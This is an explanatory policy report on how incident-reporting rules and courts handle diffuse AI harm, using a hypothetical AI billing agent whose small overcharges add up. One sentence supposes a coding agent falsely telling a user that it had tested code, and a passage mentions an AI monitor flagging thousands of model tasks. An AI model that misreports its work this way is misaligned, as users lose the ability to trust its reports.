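| An army reportedly used AI to choose targets | Discard |
| OpenAI allegedly failed to warn the authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard |
| Russian military intelligence funded AI-written fake news | Escalate |
| A Russian-linked network of websites planted disinformation for chatbots to learn | Escalate |

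The procedure worked best on sudden, severe incidents with a clear chain of events, such as the espionage. The Grok images and the psychological harm were harder because both consist of many small parts. At the peak, thousands of unconnected users were producing about 6,700 sexualised images an hour. Gomez and colleagues estimate that one such image might score 2 or 3 for severity, while the whole pattern reaches 4 or 5. Without the fourth criterion, the procedure would have assessed each image separately, and none would have been severe enough.

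The case of psychological harm rests on OpenAI's figure that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or around 500,000 people, show signs of risk for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. The figure doesn't measure how many of them ChatGPT has harmed, and among roughly 700 million users, many would have such problems anyway. It is usually impossible to tell from one conversation whether the person would have been better off without the chatbot. Comparing many similar people might reveal an effect that the weekly count alone can't.

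Even with the events grouped together, neither case reached Level 4 in any one category of harm on the numerical scale that Gomez and colleagues applied. Both scored 3 in several categories, but the scale has no way to combine those scores. It also does not adequately capture distress, emotional dependence or loss of dignity, which are the main harms in these cases. The researchers still classified both as "escalate" based on their assessment of the whole pattern, which is hard to reconcile with a criterion that requires Level 4. The result is sensible, since regulators had treated both cases as serious, but it seems to come more from the assessors' judgement than from the scale.

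### Four reasons why rules miss incidents

Gomez and colleagues identify four patterns that lead to under-reporting, based on these cases and the text of current rules. One is that rules require a report only after harm is confirmed. If thieves steal a model's weights, the developer may discover the theft but never learn what the thieves did with them, and SB 53 requires a report only if the theft leads to death or injury. (The researchers quote a version that also mentions property damage, which the enacted reporting section does not.) International health rules, by contrast, require a country to report even one case of smallpox. The paper covers rules as of April 2026. The Hugging Face breach, which happened later, is a good example of the same problem.

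Rules also assess incidents one at a time. The researchers contrast this with EU financial regulation, which requires firms to count computer failures together if they share a root cause. Their criticism applies well to SB 53 but less well to the AI Act, because the draft guidance considers scale when it deals with rights.

Some thresholds are impractical. A developer can't easily detect infringements of every EU law that protects fundamental rights, because someone would first have to list the obligations and decide what a breach of each looks like in the developer's data. SB 53's thresholds are clear but extremely high. A cyberattack that causes documented psychological harm among 10,000 people, a hypothetical from Gomez and colleagues, could easily fall below both 50 serious injuries and $1 billion in damage.

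The most important pattern for diffuse harm is that the rules are designed for events with a beginning and an end. The researchers use the term *standing condition* for harm that continues at a low level across a large population. The billing agent's original 1% error rate is an example, since it costs customers $60,000 a month but did not begin on any particular day. Leaving standing conditions out of the rules would mean they are never reported, but treating them as incidents would raise a permanent alarm that people would soon ignore. Gomez and colleagues instead propose watching for abnormal changes and for harm above a fixed tolerance.

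Ten incidents are too few to estimate how often any rule would fail, and the researchers chose them to cover different kinds of risk. They acknowledge that other assessors might reach different verdicts. They applied their own procedure to the incidents, not SB 53 or the AI Act, so the criticisms of the two laws depend on reading the texts. The procedure's success with the Grok images is evidence that grouping can work.

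The same procedure would probably not escalate the billing agent's errors. The fourth criterion would group the extra overcharges together because they share a root cause, the faulty update, but $360,000 a year is unlikely to count as severe. If customers in several countries lost money, the errors would probably lead to an alert at most. That high threshold is reasonable for a procedure meant to trigger an international response, but a national consumer regulator would need a much lower one.

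### The case for narrow rules

The draft guidance defends its narrow reading of Article 73 on the ground that, without a filter, authorities could receive a flow of information about incidents that require no action. A spokesperson for Cal OES likewise told Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to cover all cybersecurity incidents at AI companies.

OpenAI's monitor gave GPT-6 Astra a minor flag on about 7,400 of 54,218 tasks. If the company had to file a report on each flagged task, officials could learn almost as much from the first 400 reports and the overall rate as from all 7,400.

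But this is mainly an argument against reporting small events separately. The billing company could report a month's 75,000 wrong invoices as a single total. Regulators could still be overwhelmed if every company with an agent had to report its total, however small, so a rule for diffuse harm would need to set a minimum total for reporting.

Narrow rules also give governments little to learn from. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report on how California should apply SB 53, describes the law as a way to generate evidence for future policy. The report treats sorting incoming information as one of the state's main design choices, but it also urges California to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. From January 2027, Cal OES must produce an annual summary of the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. That summary may be very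 short if even the Hugging Face breach doesn't qualify.

Reports from the public could fill part of the gap. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* links to a portal where anyone can report a critical safety incident, but a customer's loss of $1.20 would not qualify as one. Under the law, officials must review reports from developers but may choose whether to review those from the public.

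Gomez and colleagues argue for mandatory reporting because AI developers usually see the first signs of danger and have the least incentive to reveal them. The evidence about the billing agent is more scattered. The developer may know what changed in the model, each customer sees one bill, and only the billing company has both the invoices and the correct prices. The three state laws and the AI Act's incident rules don't require the billing company to check the invoices against those prices.

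## Writing a reporting threshold that adds small events together

Banks in the European Union must already look for small failures with a common cause and add them up, a duty the billing company doesn't have. The duty comes from the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which covers computer failures and cyberattacks at financial firms. Firms must report each "major" incident to their supervisor, and the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024) defines which incidents qualify.

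### How European banks add up small failures

An incident is usually major if it affects a critical service and crosses at least two of six thresholds. It crosses one if it affects more than 100,000 clients, or more than 10% of the clients who use the service. Other thresholds cover incidents that last more than 24 hours, lead to repeated complaints from different clients, or cost the firm more than €100,000.

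Under Article 8(2), smaller incidents count together as one major incident if they have happened at least twice within six months, have the same apparent root cause, and collectively meet the test for a major incident. Because the shared cause only has to be apparent, it is harder for a firm to delay a report until its engineers have proved the cause. Firms must check for such groups of incidents every month, although the smallest firms are exempt. A related regulation, reproduced in Springflod's *Article 3 Recurring ICT-related incidents* (2025), requires firms to report each group in aggregated form.

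The rule reached its current form after a consultation. The three European Supervisory Authorities (ESAs) for banking, insurance and securities markets published the first draft in *CP Draft RTS on classification of ICT incidents* (2023). That draft set a three-month window and required the incidents to be similar in nature and impact as well as in cause. The authorities expected concerns about the work of tracking small incidents, but said that DORA already required firms to log and classify them all.

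Firms objected to the burden anyway, and the final version exempts the smallest firms. It also raises the absolute threshold from 50,000 to 100,000 clients and requires every major incident to affect a critical service, which apparently applies to groups of recurring incidents too. But it also broadens the rule by doubling the window to six months and no longer requiring recurring incidents to be similar in nature and impact.

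Suppose the billing company were a bank. The faulty update produces 25,000 extra wrong invoices a month. If these fall at random, they reach about 99,000 different customers in four months and 124,000 in five, so the company would cross the client threshold in the fifth month. Repeated complaints from different customers could meet the second threshold, even though hardly anyone had lost more than a dollar or two. But it is doubtful that DORA would cover these errors, because it defines an incident as something that compromises the security of computer systems, and a model that misreads a discount may not do that. Even if DORA did cover them, errors from the older 1% rate would not count unless someone found a common cause for them.

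### The weaker rule for digital services

Article 4 of the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2690* (2024) sets a similar rule for cloud providers, online marketplaces, search engines and social networks. It also requires at least two incidents within six months with the same apparent root cause. But it adds up only the company's own direct financial loss, which must exceed €500,000 or 5% of annual turnover, whichever is lower.

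An online marketplace must report any single outage that completely cuts off more than 5% of its users in the EU. But it doesn't have to report twenty outages that each cut off 4%, unless together they cost it enough money.

Neither rule seems to have changed in 2026. The EU's legal database still listed the banking rule as in force in April and the digital services rule in July. In January, the Commission proposed amendments to the directive behind the digital services rule, but the changes described in Heise's *Cybersecurity* concern which companies the directive covers. In May, EU governments agreed on standard reporting forms, according to the European Commission's *NIS2 Cooperation Group adopts common templates for incident reporting* (2026).

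### Related attacks under American securities law

Publicly traded American companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to a reasonable investor. The definition of an incident in eCFR's *§ 229.106 (Item 106) Cybersecurity* includes "a series of related unauthorized occurrences" but sets no time window or amount.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) first proposed a separate duty to disclose a series of immaterial incidents when they became material in total. According to *SEC adopts comprehensive cybersecurity disclosure requirements*, by the law firm Cooley, the SEC dropped this duty and instead extended its definition of an incident to include related occurrences. A legal commentary on JD Supra gives the examples of one attacker carrying out many small attacks and several attackers exploiting the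 same vulnerability.

The shared vulnerability example is useful for AI agents because it connects harm done by people who have never met. A thousand companies whose agents make the same mistake may share only the model. Otherwise the definition suits diffuse harm poorly. The billing agent has permission to send invoices, so its errors are not "unauthorized", and an investor has little reason to worry about a fault that slightly increases revenue.

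The definition may not last. In January 2026, SEC chair Atkins invited comments on how to avoid making companies disclose immaterial information (*Statement by Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K*, 2026). According to freewritings.law, five financial trade associations then asked the SEC to rescind or narrow its cybersecurity disclosure rules. The definition was still in the regulations in mid-June.

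### Reporting a rise instead of a total

Under Article 88 of the EU's Medical Device Regulation, a manufacturer must report any statistically significant increase in the frequency or severity of non-serious incidents if the increase could make the device's risks unacceptable compared with its benefits. The manufacturer states in advance how often it expects such incidents, how long it will observe them and which statistical method it will use.

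This rule doesn't require a common cause. A manufacturer can see that an insulin pump's false alarms have doubled long before anyone knows why. But the manufacturer chooses the baseline, so a device with many expected faults can keep having them without triggering a trend report.

Statistical significance is also a poor measure of importance. If the billing company could check all 5 million invoices in a month, a rise from 50,000 wrong ones to 50,500 would be statistically significant, although it would cost customers only $600. If the company checked 15,000 invoices, errors would have to rise by about 16%, costing customers an extra $9,600 a month, to pass the same test. A company that checks fewer invoices therefore has less to report. A rule for agents would need to set the sample size and a minimum rise in dollars or per cent.

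### Tolerances for harm that never stops

A rule based on increases in harm will miss harm that continues at a steady level, such as the billing agent's original errors. For such harm, a regulator can set a *tolerance* in advance. An organisation must act or report when the continuing harm exceeds that level.

Gomez and colleagues take the idea from finance. Financial firms expect some fraud every month, compare their losses with a baseline and escalate when the losses exceed a set tolerance. The Bank of England assumes that disruptions will happen and makes firms set *impact tolerances*, the most disruption they can accept to each important service. A bank might decide that its customers can go without card payments for at most four hours.

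A tolerance can also catch harm that is already included in the baseline. A limit of $50,000 a month would have exposed the billing agent's errors even before the update.

Gomez and colleagues propose three kinds of reportable event for continuing harm from AI: a sudden rise above the baseline, a sustained increase over a set period, and the crossing of a fixed threshold. They argue that regulators must first agree on categories of harm, then require continuous monitoring, and only then set the limits. OpenAI's estimate of about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week concerns mental health. Anthropic studied 1.5 million conversations with Claude for "disempowerment potential", roughly the risk that a chatbot weakens people's judgement. It found severe cases in fewer than 1 in 1,000, but a rising share between late 2024 and late 2025. Because the two companies measured different things, we can't use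 their figures to compare how much harm their products do. Nobody had set a level at which the rise would call for action, either. Gomez and colleagues warn that until somebody does, each developer in effect sets its own baseline.

Watching for a rise also requires an unbiased count. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) notes that media interest alone can inflate the totals in public databases. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) describes a model that divides incidents by an estimate of use, adjusts for public attention with Google search data, and corrects for the days or months between an event and its report. The billing company knows exactly how many invoices it sent, so it doesn't need to estimate use. But if it relied on complaints, it would need to correct for delay, because the latest month would always look better than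 it was until the remaining complaints arrived.

A reporting limit only sets when a company must tell a regulator about harm. The company still owes each customer a refund, and the regulator can still act on errors below the limit. A consumer group could object that a limit of $100,000 in six months would let a company take $99,000 every half-year and tell nobody. But having no limit isn't stricter. The billing company took $60,000 a month for years without anyone deciding that this was acceptable.

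That reply is convincing for money, where the law sets who owes what. It is weaker for oversold work or unwanted emails, where often nobody owes anyone anything. The reporting limit may then be the only limit, and managers will probably treat it as permission for anything below it. A regulator could lower the limit every year or publish the totals that fall below it, but either would make the rule more expensive to run.

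### A rule for the billing agent

The following draft combines a tolerance with a duty to report increases. Its figures are invented.

1. A company must add together all overcharges from one automated billing system, whatever their cause. Companies under common ownership that share a system count as one.
2. It must report if these overcharges cost customers more than $100,000 in any six months, before refunds.
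3. It must estimate the total every month from a random sample of invoices.
4. While the total stays above the limit, it must report again every six months. It must also report at the next monthly check if overcharges have risen by more than a quarter since its last report.
5. A report, or the lack of one, does not change what the company owes its customers.

The draft adds together errors from the same billing system so that the company can start counting before it knows the cause. The total therefore also includes the original 1% of errors, which may have hundreds of causes. Engineers can't tell from the total alone what to repair, so the report should list any causes the company has found.

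The six-month period follows the European rules and gives small losses time to add up. With the words "any six months", the company can count backwards, so a fault it discovers a year late still counts. This wording also removes the incentive to push losses across the boundary between two fixed half-years.

The total is in dollars because the rule is about harm to customers, not the agent's reliability. To reach it, this company would have to overcharge customers by about $16,700 a month, which at $1.20 per error means errors on 0.28% of its invoices. A company that sends 100,000 invoices a month would have to get 14% of them wrong. A regulator that also wanted to find small companies with very unreliable agents could borrow DORA's threshold of 10% of clients, but it would then receive many reports about small sums.

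A monthly check matches the billing cycle. Checking 15,000 invoices would cost the company $18,000 a month, and chance would rarely move the estimate by more than about 16%. Chance alone would seldom cause an apparent rise of 25%, while the update's 50% increase would almost always show up in its first full month. The company's engineers should check more often, since a CUSUM on the same daily samples would alert them to the increase in about eight days. Smaller companies could check far fewer invoices. The one that sends 100,000 a month could learn from about 300 that it was far below the limit.

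### What happens when one choice changes

The table applies the draft to six months before the update and six months after it, then changes one choice at a time. The limit stays at $100,000.

| Version of the rule | Before the update | After the update | Report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| As drafted | $360,000 | $540,000 | Both times |
| Count the company's loss | about $2,200 | about $3,200 | Never |
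| Use a one-month window | $60,000 | $90,000 | Never |
| Link by the faulty update | $0 | $180,000 | Only after the update |

The company's loss is tiny because most customers never notice. The figures are based on two assumptions: one wrong invoice in 1,000 leads to a complaint, and each complaint costs the company a $1.20 refund and $6 of staff time. The company keeps the rest of the overcharges as extra revenue.

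But if the company found the fault and repaid everyone, its loss after the update would rise to more than $540,000 and it would have to report. Counting the company's loss therefore favours companies that keep the money. Both European rules have this weakness to some degree, because they count refunds and compensation among a firm's losses. A supervisor could still argue that refunds the company owes already count, because the banking rule includes losses that are "likely" and the digital services rule includes those an incident is "capable of causing".

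A firm's own losses can also be hard to calculate. The ESAs noted that firms had almost never used the economic criterion in earlier EU rules on payment incidents, and that the industry generally found it too complex. DORA therefore lists the costs to include. Customers' losses are easier to calculate in the billing case, because each is the price charged minus the correct price.

The one-month window fails only because the limit stayed at $100,000. For steady harm, $100,000 in six months is equivalent to about $16,700 in one month, and the shorter window would lead to an earlier report. When harm is uneven, the two rules can give different results. For example, a single bad day that cost customers $20,000 would exceed the monthly limit but not the six-month one. A longer window suits a rule meant to catch persistent faults, while a rule meant to catch sudden ones needs a short window and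 a proportionally lower limit.

### Disputed root causes and divided systems

Rules that link events by root cause lead to disputes about what the cause was. Suppose the update made the agent misread a discount, round some prices up and occasionally bill for an extra day. If each mistake costs customers $60,000 in six months, the company can claim that there were three root causes and that the losses from each were below $100,000. A regulator would answer that there was one cause, the update. A company could also describe the cause so broadly ("language models make mistakes") that every error it ever made would be added together.

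A rule could presume that errors which began after the same update share a cause, unless the company shows otherwise. Gomez and colleagues define causes more flexibly, distinguishing technical, capability and contextual causes, with different time windows. Under their approach, the sexualised images that unconnected users made with Grok could share a cause, because the same model capability produced them all.

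The draft avoids arguments about causes but creates arguments about what counts as one system. The company could divide its billing among six regional systems, each with $90,000 of overcharges in six months. The regulator would then have to decide how much code, data or staff two systems can share before they count as one.

### Harm that no single company can see

If ten companies use the same faulty model and each sends a tenth of the invoices, each overcharges its customers by $54,000 in six months. None has to report, although the total is still $540,000. The model's developer could connect the cases but doesn't have the invoices.

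Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, reviewed incident reporting in nine American industries and suggested separate channels for the different groups that may have relevant information. They cite an estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft are reported to the US aviation authority. Most reports come through one system, but at least ten others contribute, and some of these add details about collisions already on record.

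For billing errors, companies below the limit could send a regulator their monthly total and the version of the model they used. The regulator would add up the totals for each version and ask the developer about any that stood out. Wei and Heim found that few reporting systems succeed at both learning from mistakes and punishing them, because fear of punishment discourages voluntary reports. The small totals might therefore need a separate channel where companies aren't penalized for what they disclose.

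### Too many reports, and harm that stays under the limit

A lower limit would also catch the ten companies, but it would catch almost every other company too. With a limit of $10,000 in six months, a company that sends 5 million invoices a month would have to report if it overcharged one customer in 3,600 by $1.20. Most large companies would probably exceed that limit all the time, and officials would soon stop reading the reports.

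Any window also leaves some continuing harm unreported. A company that overcharges its customers by $16,000 a month never reaches $100,000 in six months, yet it takes $960,000 in five years. A second limit of $150,000 in two years would make this reportable after ten months, but would still exclude overcharges of $6,000 a month. With no window, even the smallest continuing fault would eventually become reportable. The company could instead publish its yearly total, whatever the amount, which would take little extra work because the draft already requires a monthly estimate.

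## Recovering many small losses through courts and regulators

Publishing the total loss wouldn't return any money to the billing company's customers. In the year after the update, the agent overcharges about 829,000 of them at least once, and they lose about $1.30 each. Hardly any of them will sue. Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge, wrote in 2004 that "only a lunatic or a fanatic sues for $30". In California, the fee for filing a small claim starts at $30, and a customer who won would have spent a morning recovering about $1.30.

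In a *class action*, one customer sues on behalf of everyone in the same position. Most American class actions for money cover everyone in the class who doesn't opt out, so people who never noticed the error can share in the result. Courts usually pay the lawyers from the recovery, often about a quarter of it, so a lawyer who would refuse a case worth $1.30 might take one worth $1.08 million.

A class action combines many people's claims into one lawsuit. Under federal Rule 23, class members must share questions of law or fact, and in a claim for damages those shared questions must outweigh the individual ones. Under a 2005 law, most class actions based on state law can go to federal court only if the members' claims total more than $5 million. The billing agent would need more than four and a half years to overcharge that much, so the case would probably stay in state court.

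### Concrete injury

In federal court, every person who wants damages must have suffered a concrete harm. The Supreme Court applied this requirement strictly in *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021). TransUnion, a credit reporting agency, compared only people's first and last names with a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers, and put an alert in the file of anyone whose name matched. In 2011 a car dealer saw the alert on Sergio Ramirez's credit report and refused to sell him a car.

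Ramirez sued for a class of 8,185 people with such alerts. During the seven months the case covered, TransUnion sent misleading reports about 1,853 of them to other businesses. The alerts about the other 6,332 stayed in its own files. A jury awarded damages to the whole class, and an appeals court approved about $40 million.

The Supreme Court reversed the award 5–4. It likened the 1,853 people's harm to defamation, which courts have long recognised, but held that an alert nobody else had read did no concrete harm. The credit reporting law allowed damages of $100 to $1,000 per person for wilful violations, but Congress could not create an injury just by setting damages for it. Ramirez also complained that TransUnion's letters to the class were badly formatted. Only he could sue over that because, according to SCOTUSblog, no other class member had shown that they had even opened the letters.

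The billing agent's victims would pass this test. The Court said that monetary harms "readily" count as concrete, and it set no minimum, so $1.20 is enough. Other diffuse harms are less certain to qualify. If a coding agent falsely told a user that it had tested some code, and the code worked anyway, the user looks more like one of the 6,332. A federal appeals court held in 2019 that the time wasted on one unwanted text message was too little to sue over, but it reversed that position in 2023 in *Drazen v. Pinto*. Rob Pike's lost minute might therefore be a concrete injury, though he would still need a law that entitled him to damages.

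The constitutional rule binds only federal courts. Justice Clarence Thomas, who dissented, suggested that TransUnion's win might be a "pyrrhic victory", because people with claims like those of the 6,332 could sue in state courts with looser rules.

### Proof that covers everyone

In its analysis of *TransUnion v. Ramirez*, the law firm BCLP concludes that federal courts can no longer hear "no injury" class actions. But the Supreme Court didn't decide in that case whether a judge must remove uninjured people from a class before allowing the class action to proceed. It agreed to consider a similar question in a later case, then dismissed that case in 2025 without answering it.

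The timing matters because sorting the injured from the uninjured may require too much individual evidence for a class action to be possible. Class Defense Blog's *Supreme Court Adopts Robust View of Article III Standing Limitations in TransUnion* (2021) highlights a footnote citing *Cordoba v. DIRECTV*, in which an appeals court reversed the approval of a class for this reason. The problem is real, though the blog's law firm represented DIRECTV and so has an interest in reading the footnote broadly.

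For the billing agent, the answer depends on the records. If the company's logs contain the price charged and the contract terms, a program can calculate every customer's loss, and one expert can explain the method for all of them. If many of the correct prices depend on what a salesperson promised over the phone, the case becomes hundreds of thousands of small, separate disputes.

A random sample would only partly solve this. In *Tyson Foods v. Bouaphakeo* (2016), workers at a pork plant sued for unpaid time spent putting on protective clothing. Their employer had not recorded this time, and the Supreme Court let the workers use averages from an expert's study because each of them could have relied on the same study in a separate lawsuit. Those workers all put on protective clothing, but most of the billing company's customers were never overcharged. A sample showing that 1.5% of invoices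 are wrong is excellent evidence of the total but almost no evidence that the agent overcharged a particular customer.

### Arbitration clauses

The company can prevent most of these arguments by changing its terms of service to require customers to take disputes to a private arbitrator, one customer at a time. Many American consumer contracts do this.

Vincent and Liza Concepcion had signed a contract with AT&T that required arbitration and banned class claims. AT&T advertised free phones and then charged them $30.22 in sales tax, and they joined a class action. California's courts had been refusing to enforce such bans where a company was accused of deliberately cheating large numbers of consumers out of small sums, because the ban would in practice excuse the company from responsibility. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), the US Supreme Court held by five votes to four that the Federal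 Arbitration Act overrode California's rule.

The dissenting justices argued that small claims would disappear without class proceedings. Justice Antonin Scalia, quoted in ABA Journal's *The End of Consumer Class Actions?*, replied for the majority that states could not require a procedure inconsistent with the Act "even if it is desirable for unrelated reasons". He thus accepted that small claims might disappear and treated this as a matter for Congress.

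Under AT&T's clause, the company paid the costs of any claim that wasn't frivolous, and a customer who won more than AT&T's last offer would receive at least $7,500. The trial judge thought customers might do better this way than in a class action. That may be true of customers who complain, but AT&T could settle each complaint by paying $30.22 and would owe nothing to customers who never read their bills.

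Few people used arbitration clauses to recover small losses. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau studied arbitration over several kinds of financial product, including credit cards and payday loans, and found only about 25 cases a year in which consumers brought claims of $1,000 or less. In 2017 the bureau banned arbitration clauses that blocked class actions, but Congress overturned the ban within months.

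Before the ruling, the law professor Brian Fitzpatrick warned that a win for AT&T could "end class-action litigation in America as we know it", according to ABA Journal. The ruling didn't go that far, partly because an arbitration clause normally binds only people who have agreed to it. The victims of the card fraud that the FTC halted had no contract with the fake merchants, and strangers who receive an agent's emails have none with its owner. The billing company's customers do have a contract with the company, so a clause would probably block their class action.

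### Thousands of arbitrations at once

Lawyers found a way to use arbitration clauses against the companies that wrote them. The companies had promised to pay most of the fees, so a law firm could sign up thousands of customers or workers and file a separate claim for each, a tactic known as *mass arbitration*. In 2019 thousands of couriers filed claims against the delivery company DoorDash, which refused to pay the fees. In February 2020 a federal judge, William Alsup, ordered the company to arbitrate with 5,010 of them, at a cost of about $9.5 million in initial fees. He remarked on the "hypocrisy" of a company that had forced its workers into arbitration and now wanted to avoid it. Amazon faced about 75,000 claims over recordings by its Alexa devices, and in 2021 it dropped its arbitration clause.

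If 10,000 of the billing company's customers filed claims and each claim cost the company $500 in fees, it would owe $5 million to resolve claims worth $13,000. It would presumably settle for an amount that depended on the fees and very little on the harm. The law firm would also have to find 10,000 people who knew that the agent had overcharged them by a dollar and were willing to sign a form.

Companies and arbitration providers have since made the tactic less powerful. Since 2024 the American Arbitration Association has charged businesses a flat $8,125 to begin a mass case, with larger fees only if the claims go further. Some companies now require customers to bring claims in batches. But in *Heckman v. Live Nation* (2024), an appeals court refused to enforce rules under which the results of a few test cases could bind ticket buyers who had no chance to take part.

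### Getting the money to the victims

Even a successful class action has to reach its members. In 1966 Morton Eisen, who had lost $70, sued on behalf of about six million investors over excessive fees on small share trades. The Supreme Court ruled in *Eisen v. Carlisle & Jacquelin* (1974) that he had to pay $225,000 to send letters to the 2.25 million members whose names he could find. The case could not continue on those terms. Courts now allow much cheaper notice by email, but many people delete such emails unread.

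Most settlements that require a claim form pay few of the people entitled to money. In 2019 the FTC examined 149 consumer settlements and found that the median claim rate was 9%. The average, weighted by the number of people notified, was 4%. If 4% of the billing company's victims filled in a form, they would recover about $43,000 of the $1.08 million.

If paying people individually is impractical, a court may approve a payment to a related cause instead. Lawyers call this *cy pres*, from an old French phrase for "as near as possible". For example, the billing company might pay a charity that checks bills for poor households.

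Google once agreed to an $8.5 million settlement over claims that it had passed people's search terms to other websites. The class had about 129 million members, so dividing the $5.3 million left for distribution equally would have given each about four cents. The money was to go instead to six universities and other organisations working on internet privacy. Class members who hadn't brought the case themselves would get nothing, while their lawyers would get more than $2 million. Critics noted that Google had already donated to some of the recipients and that the lawyers had attended some of the universities.

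Supporters of such payments argue that the company still gives up the money, which matters if the aim is to deter other companies. Critics object that people lose their right to sue and receive nothing for it, while their lawyers have little reason to look harder for a way to pay them. The later history of the Google case supports the critics. In *Frank v. Gaos* (2019), the Supreme Court sent the case back over doubts about whether the plaintiffs had suffered a concrete injury. The parties then agreed to a $23 million settlement with an estimated payment of $7.70 to each person who filed a claim, which was practical because so few people were likely to file.

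A company can also return money by temporarily lowering its prices. A Los Angeles taxi firm's fares were reduced this way after a customer sued it for overcharging. The passengers who benefited weren't exactly the ones who had overpaid, but nobody had to track down the overcharged passengers to repay them.

### Two British cases

Britain has no general equivalent of the American class action, and the results of claims there depend heavily on the kind of loss. Richard Lloyd, a consumer campaigner, sued Google for secretly tracking more than four million iPhone users in 2011 and 2012. He sought the same sum for everyone to avoid asking each user what had happened. He suggested £750 each, which would have come to about £3 billion.

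The UK Supreme Court unanimously stopped the case in *Lloyd v Google* (2021). The data protection law then in force gave compensation for financial loss or distress, and the Court held that losing control of one's data was neither. Some users had done a lot of private browsing during those months and others almost none, so there was no basis for a uniform award without individual proof. Lord Leggatt suggested that a representative could first establish that Google had broken the law, after which individuals could claim damages. He recognised that nobody would finance the first stage, because it would produce no money.

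His judgment is more encouraging for people who were billed incorrectly. He gave the example of a company that wrongly charges everyone in a group the same fixed fee, where a court can calculate the total without hearing from each person. The billing agent's errors average $1.20 but vary, so the example fits best if the update misreads one discount by a fixed amount.

Competition law has a separate procedure that lets a tribunal award one total for the whole class. Walter Merricks used it to sue Mastercard in 2016 on behalf of about 46 million people. He argued that shops had passed on Mastercard's unlawful card fees through slightly higher prices over about 16 years. Nobody could say how much of the price of a loaf of bread was due to these fees, but the Supreme Court held in *Mastercard v Merricks* (2020) that difficulty in measuring the loss was no reason to refuse a trial.

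Merricks claimed about £14 billion, or roughly £300 a person. After losing several rulings on what he could recover, he settled in December 2024 for £200 million, about 1.4% of the claim and a little over £4 a person. The tribunal approved the settlement in 2025 over the objections of the fund that had paid for the case. It set aside half the money for consumers, and most of the rest was for the fund's costs and return. The tribunal assumed that about 5% of consumers would claim and receive around £45 each, an amount large enough to be worth claiming only because so few people were expected to claim it.

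### Representative actions in the EU

The EU's Representative Actions Directive, which has applied since June 2023, lets qualifying consumer organisations and public bodies sue. They can ask a court to stop a practice without showing that any consumer has lost money, or seek refunds and compensation. The defendant must have broken an EU law listed in the directive's annex. Article 110 of the AI Act added that Act to the list from August 2026, so an organisation can now sue a company for, say, building a chatbot that doesn't tell people it is an AI.

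The billing company's customers wouldn't need the AI Act, because the list already includes laws on unfair commercial practices and contract terms. Their main difficulty would be joining the case. The directive lets each country choose between opt-in and opt-out, but people who live in another country must always opt in. Dutch law generally includes Dutch residents unless they opt out, while German law includes only people who register. If 1% of the 829,000 customers registered, their claims would total about $10,800, which is too little for any organisation to run a lawsuit on.

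EU courts may not reject a data protection claim for being too small. In *Österreichische Post* (2023), Austria's postal service had used an algorithm to guess people's political views. One man, upset that it had linked him to a particular party, claimed €1,000. The EU's Court of Justice ruled that a breach of the data protection rules doesn't by itself entitle anyone to compensation, so he had to show that he had suffered damage. But the damage didn't have to reach a minimum level of seriousness. The Court thought a minimum would lead judges in different countries to reach different results.

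This is the opposite of a cut-off like the $5 one considered earlier, although national courts can still award very little. In November 2024, Germany's highest civil court ruled in a case where strangers had collected Facebook users' phone numbers. It held that loss of control over personal data could alone be enough for compensation, and suggested that €100 might be appropriate. Under *Lloyd v Google*, loss of control alone did not qualify for compensation, but that case concerned an older law.

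### Software as a product

A new EU Product Liability Directive will apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Under it, people can claim compensation from the manufacturer of a defective product without proving that the manufacturer was careless. The directive expressly covers software, including AI systems, but not free open-source software developed outside a commercial activity.

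The 1985 directive excluded property damage below €500. The new one has no minimum, and it also covers the destruction or corruption of data that people don't use for professional purposes. If a defective agent deletes a few family photographs from each of 100,000 computers, each owner can now claim the cost of recovering them, however small. Product liability is on the representative actions list as well, so an organisation could bring all the claims in a single action.

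The directive does not cover purely financial losses. If the billing agent overcharges a customer, the customer loses money but suffers no injury and no damage to property or data, and so must rely on the contract or on consumer law.

### Public enforcement

A regulator can act even when no customer has a reason to sue, and arbitration clauses between a company and its customers don't bind the regulator. Under American law on unfair practices, the Federal Trade Commission can act against a practice that causes substantial injury if consumers can't reasonably avoid the injury and the practice's benefits don't outweigh it. In its 1980 policy statement, the agency explained that an injury may be substantial if it does "a small harm to a large number of people".

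In 1980 Orkin, a pest control company, raised the annual fees on about 207,000 termite protection contracts that had promised a fixed fee. The increases brought in more than $7 million over the next few years, or about $34 a contract. The Federal Trade Commission ordered Orkin to restore the old fees. Orkin appealed, and in 1988 a federal court upheld the order, agreeing that a small yearly loss to each customer could be a substantial injury when so many customers suffered it.

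The same reasoning would apply to the billing agent's smaller total of $1.08 million. The company might argue that customers could have avoided the loss by checking their bills. It would be odd to call that a reasonable way to avoid it, since checking and disputing an invoice takes more time than the error is worth.

Getting the money back is harder than stopping the practice. For decades the FTC asked courts to order refunds under a section of its statute that mentions only injunctions. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court unanimously ruled that this section doesn't authorise such orders. The FTC can still seek refunds for an unfair practice through a longer process, but it must show that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. An honest mistake by a billing agent wouldn't meet that standard, though the company's conduct might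 if its managers saw the error rate rise and kept the money.

States can impose penalties without that proof. California's unfair competition law allows up to $2,500 per violation, even without intent, so the maximum depends on what counts as a violation. If the faulty update is one violation, the maximum is $2,500. Counting each of the 900,000 wrong invoices would raise it to $2.25 billion, and counting each customer would make it about $2.07 billion. California's Supreme Court counted victims in a 1973 case about false statements by encyclopaedia sellers. Judges then set the amount per violation according to the seriousness of the conduct, its duration and the company's finances, so the penalty here would be far below the multibillion-dollar maximums.

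### What each remedy would do for the billing agent

Suppose a settlement fund equals the customers' whole loss for the year, and notice and payment cost $2 per customer. Those costs total about $1.66 million, more than the fund contains, so the customers receive nothing even before legal fees.

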